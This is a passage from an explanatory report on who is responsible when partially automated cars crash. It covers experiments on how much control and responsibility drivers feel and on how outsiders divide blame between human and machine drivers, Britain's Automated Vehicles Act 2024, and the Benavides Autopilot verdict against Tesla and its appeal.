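George and colleagues suggest that a driver who reacts late has to make a larger correction, which may feel more like being in control. If so, drivers could feel most in control when they have come closest to losing control. But the link between late reactions and feeling in control is only a correlation, and the results for shared steering do not fully fit this pattern, because drivers tended both to react faster and to report more control with it than with traded steering.

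Drivers felt fairly responsible with both shared and traded steering, and their ratings did not differ significantly between the two. In written answers, one driver reported feeling less responsible in the traded mode when their hands were off the wheel, and another in the shared mode when the system seemed to force a movement.

The researchers told drivers to intervene if the automation behaved unsafely, which probably influenced these ratings. George and colleagues think this instruction was enough to make drivers accept responsibility, even where the system's limits might have prevented them from fulfilling it. A carmaker could therefore make drivers fully aware of their responsibility without making them any more able to prevent a crash, and those drivers might accept being moral crumple zones.

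With only 24 participants, the experiment could easily have missed real links. It measured responsibility with a single question, and drivers could steer but not brake, so they could do less than they could in a real car. The ratings also show only whether drivers felt responsible, not whether blaming them would have been fair.

### How people divide the blame

Awad and colleagues studied how outsiders judge the two parties. They described a car with a main driver, who drives, and a secondary driver, who monitors and should correct any mistake. Either could be a human or a machine. In the first study, 786 American adults recruited online each read about one kind of car and two fatal accidents:

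- **Bad intervention:** the main driver correctly stays in the lane, but the secondary driver steers into another lane and kills a pedestrian there. Only the secondary driver has made a mistake.
- **Missed intervention:** the main driver stays in a lane where a pedestrian is walking, and the secondary driver does not swerve. Both have made a mistake.

Participants then rated, from 0 to 100, how much each driver was to blame and how much each had caused the death. The two ratings followed the same pattern, so the researchers combined them.

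| Main driver and secondary driver | Bad intervention: main | Bad intervention: secondary | Missed intervention: main | Missed intervention: secondary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human and human | 21 | 84 | 74 | 74 |
| Human and machine | 19 | 84 | 78 | 53 |
| Machine and human | 16 | 87 | 57 | 73 |
| Machine and machine | 22 | 81 | 68 | 69 |

When only the secondary driver made a mistake, that driver received most of the blame, whether human or machine. When a human and a machine both made mistakes, the machine received less blame, whichever of them was the secondary driver.

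The cars with two humans or two machines help to explain this gap. Two humans who both failed received equal blame, and so did two machines, so the gap does not come from being the main or the secondary driver. A machine that failed as main driver received a blame score of 68 when its partner was another machine but 57 when its partner was human, although it had done the same thing, so the gap is not simply due to people blaming machines very little. Humans were not blamed less when their partner was a machine.

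A second study, with 779 people, compared the shared cars with cars that had a single driver. Some participants rated the car and others its manufacturer. In the missed-intervention case, a machine driving alone scored 76, the same as a human driving alone. When the machine shared the driving with a human, it scored 60 as the main driver and 49 as the secondary driver.

People rated humans and machines about equally competent, so perceived competence does not explain why they blamed the machine less. Awad and colleagues leave the cause open but suggest that people may be unsure what blaming a machine means, though this alone would not explain why a human partner makes such a difference.

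A third study, with 973 people, replaced the clear mistakes with a choice between killing one pedestrian and killing five. Whether a driver was human or machine made no significant difference to how much blame participants assigned. People may therefore blame machines less than humans only when both have clearly made a mistake.

### Whether the blame is deserved

These experiments measure what people think, which may not be right. Blaming a machine's maker less because the other driver was human looks like a bias, since it is hard to see why the maker should be less responsible if the machine does the same thing in the same role.

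One possible justification is that a single company may be responsible for both failures when both drivers are machines, but for only one when the other driver is human. Participants may have raised each machine's score in the all-machine case to reflect this. But that would not explain why a machine that shares a car with a human scores lower than the human does.

The stories also omit how long the human had been watching, whether anything had weakened their attention and how many seconds they had to respond, which are the details that matter most for the third premise. Participants could not take account of an inability that nobody told them about, whereas a jury can hear evidence on all these points.

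Awad and colleagues predict that when both parties make mistakes, juries will be too lenient towards carmakers, who will then have too little reason to improve their designs. They see a precedent in the years before the 1960s, when courts blamed crash deaths on bad driving and rarely asked whether a safer car would have protected its occupants. Regulation changed that, and the researchers suggest that cars with shared control may need it too.

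They also found that when a machine wrongly intervenes in a car that a human mainly drives, people blame the machine far more than the human. Companies that sell automatic emergency steering could therefore face strong public anger after a single mistaken swerve, however many crashes the feature prevents.

### Drivers' liability under partial automation

Under partial automation, the law generally treats the supervising human as the driver, so that person commits the offence if the car speeds or runs a red light. Police can apply this rule easily, but it largely assumes that the driver can intervene.

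Claims for compensation can divide responsibility more finely than criminal cases can. An injured person can sue the driver for negligence and the manufacturer for selling a defective product, and a court may decide that both contributed to the injury. A driver who is guilty of a crime may therefore owe only part of the damages.

### Britain's user-in-charge

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a car can qualify as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without anyone monitoring it in order to intervene immediately. Systems such as Autopilot and BlueCruise need that monitoring, so they do not qualify and their drivers remain liable.

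While the system is driving a qualifying car, the Act calls the person in the driving seat the "user-in-charge". This person is in a position to take control but is not exercising it.

| Matter | Partial automation | Authorised self-driving feature |
|---|---|---|
| Offences in the way the car drives, such as speeding | Driver | The user-in-charge is immune; the regulator can penalise the company behind the system |
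| Insurance, roadworthiness and children's seat belts | Driver | User-in-charge |
| An unanswered transition demand | Not applicable, because the driver must always be ready | The immunity ends when the time allowed runs out |

A separate Act of 2018 covers compensation. The insurer pays people injured by a car that was driving itself and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, including the manufacturer. Victims therefore don't have to prove a software defect before they are paid.

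The 2024 Act comes close to the principle that responsibility should not exceed ability. It does not hold people responsible for driving they had no duty to watch. It also requires a transition demand to give the user-in-charge enough time to prepare, and the car must be able to deal safely with a user who does not respond. But if the time allowed is enough for an alert user and too short for one absorbed in a film, the immunity could end before the user is ready to drive.

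The Act also makes it an offence to advertise a car in a way that is likely to make people think it can drive itself when it cannot. This is relevant to the first premise, that the driver knowingly agreed to supervise.

Most of this protection is still to come, so British drivers cannot yet rely on the immunity. The Act became law in May 2024, but it needs detailed regulations before carmakers can obtain authorisation. In June 2025, the Department for Transport said it would bring forward pilots of driverless taxi-like and bus-like services to spring 2026 and implement the full Act in the second half of 2027. In December 2025, it was still asking for evidence on how the detailed rules should work.

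### The Benavides verdict

The Key Largo case went to a federal jury in Miami in 2025. Benavides' estate and Angulo argued that Autopilot was defective because it could be used on unsuitable roads, did too little to keep drivers attentive and failed to brake for the parked SUV. They also argued that Tesla had not warned drivers adequately.

In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%. Tesla owes only its share of the compensation, which is $23.1 million of Angulo's $70 million in losses and $19.5 million for the estate. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish Tesla and are not reduced for McGee's fault. Marquette University Law School reports that McGee had already settled with Benavides' side for an undisclosed sum.

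The jury blamed the human more than the company, as Awad and colleagues would have expected, but it also held the company partly responsible. One verdict is a weak test of their prediction. McGee not only missed a chance to intervene but was also pressing the accelerator. The jury also heard weeks of evidence, while participants in the experiments read a few sentences.

Tesla argues that McGee was the sole cause. It says that no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented a crash at that speed or would have stopped while the driver was pressing the accelerator. This is a strong answer to the claim about braking, but a weaker one to the other two alleged defects, which concern whether Autopilot should have been available to McGee.

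One of the plaintiffs' experts argued that a longer lockout after McGee's last strikeout would have prevented the crash. Tesla calls this speculation, and McGee might indeed have reached for his phone anyway. But a driver whose car is not steering itself has more reason to keep looking at the road. McGee admitted that paying attention would have prevented the crash, but this does not rule out the short lockout as a cause, since a crash can have two necessary causes.

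Tesla also warns that the verdict will discourage companies from adding safety features, because a reckless driver may misuse any of them. But if drivers carried all the liability, manufacturers would save little by adding a longer lockout or restricting where a system works.

### The appeal

In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, ruling that the evidence "more than supported" it, according to Claims Journal. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. Business groups support Tesla in the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America*. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also support Tesla, and in July they asked the court to reverse the judgment or at least reduce the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s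 $243M Autopilot crash verdict*.

The plaintiffs replied in September that the jury had heard enough evidence to conclude that McGee was misled about Autopilot's safety and that defects led to the crash (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). The appeal was still pending on 9 November 2026, when *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026) reported that Tesla was again blaming the driver's recklessness rather than any defect.

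Tesla's total depends heavily on what happens to the punitive damages. Tesla asked the trial judge to remove them or, failing that, to apply one of the two limits in the second and third rows below:

| If the court | Compensation | Punitive damages | Tesla owes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upholds the verdict | $42.6 million | $200 million | $242.6 million |
| Caps punitive damages at three times the compensation | $42.6 million | $127.8 million | $170.4 million |
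| Limits punitive damages to the amount of the compensation | $42.6 million | $42.6 million | $85.2 million |
| Removes punitive damages | $42.6 million | None | $42.6 million |

None of these outcomes would change the division of fault. But if the court orders a new trial on liability, another jury will have to divide the fault between McGee and Tesla.
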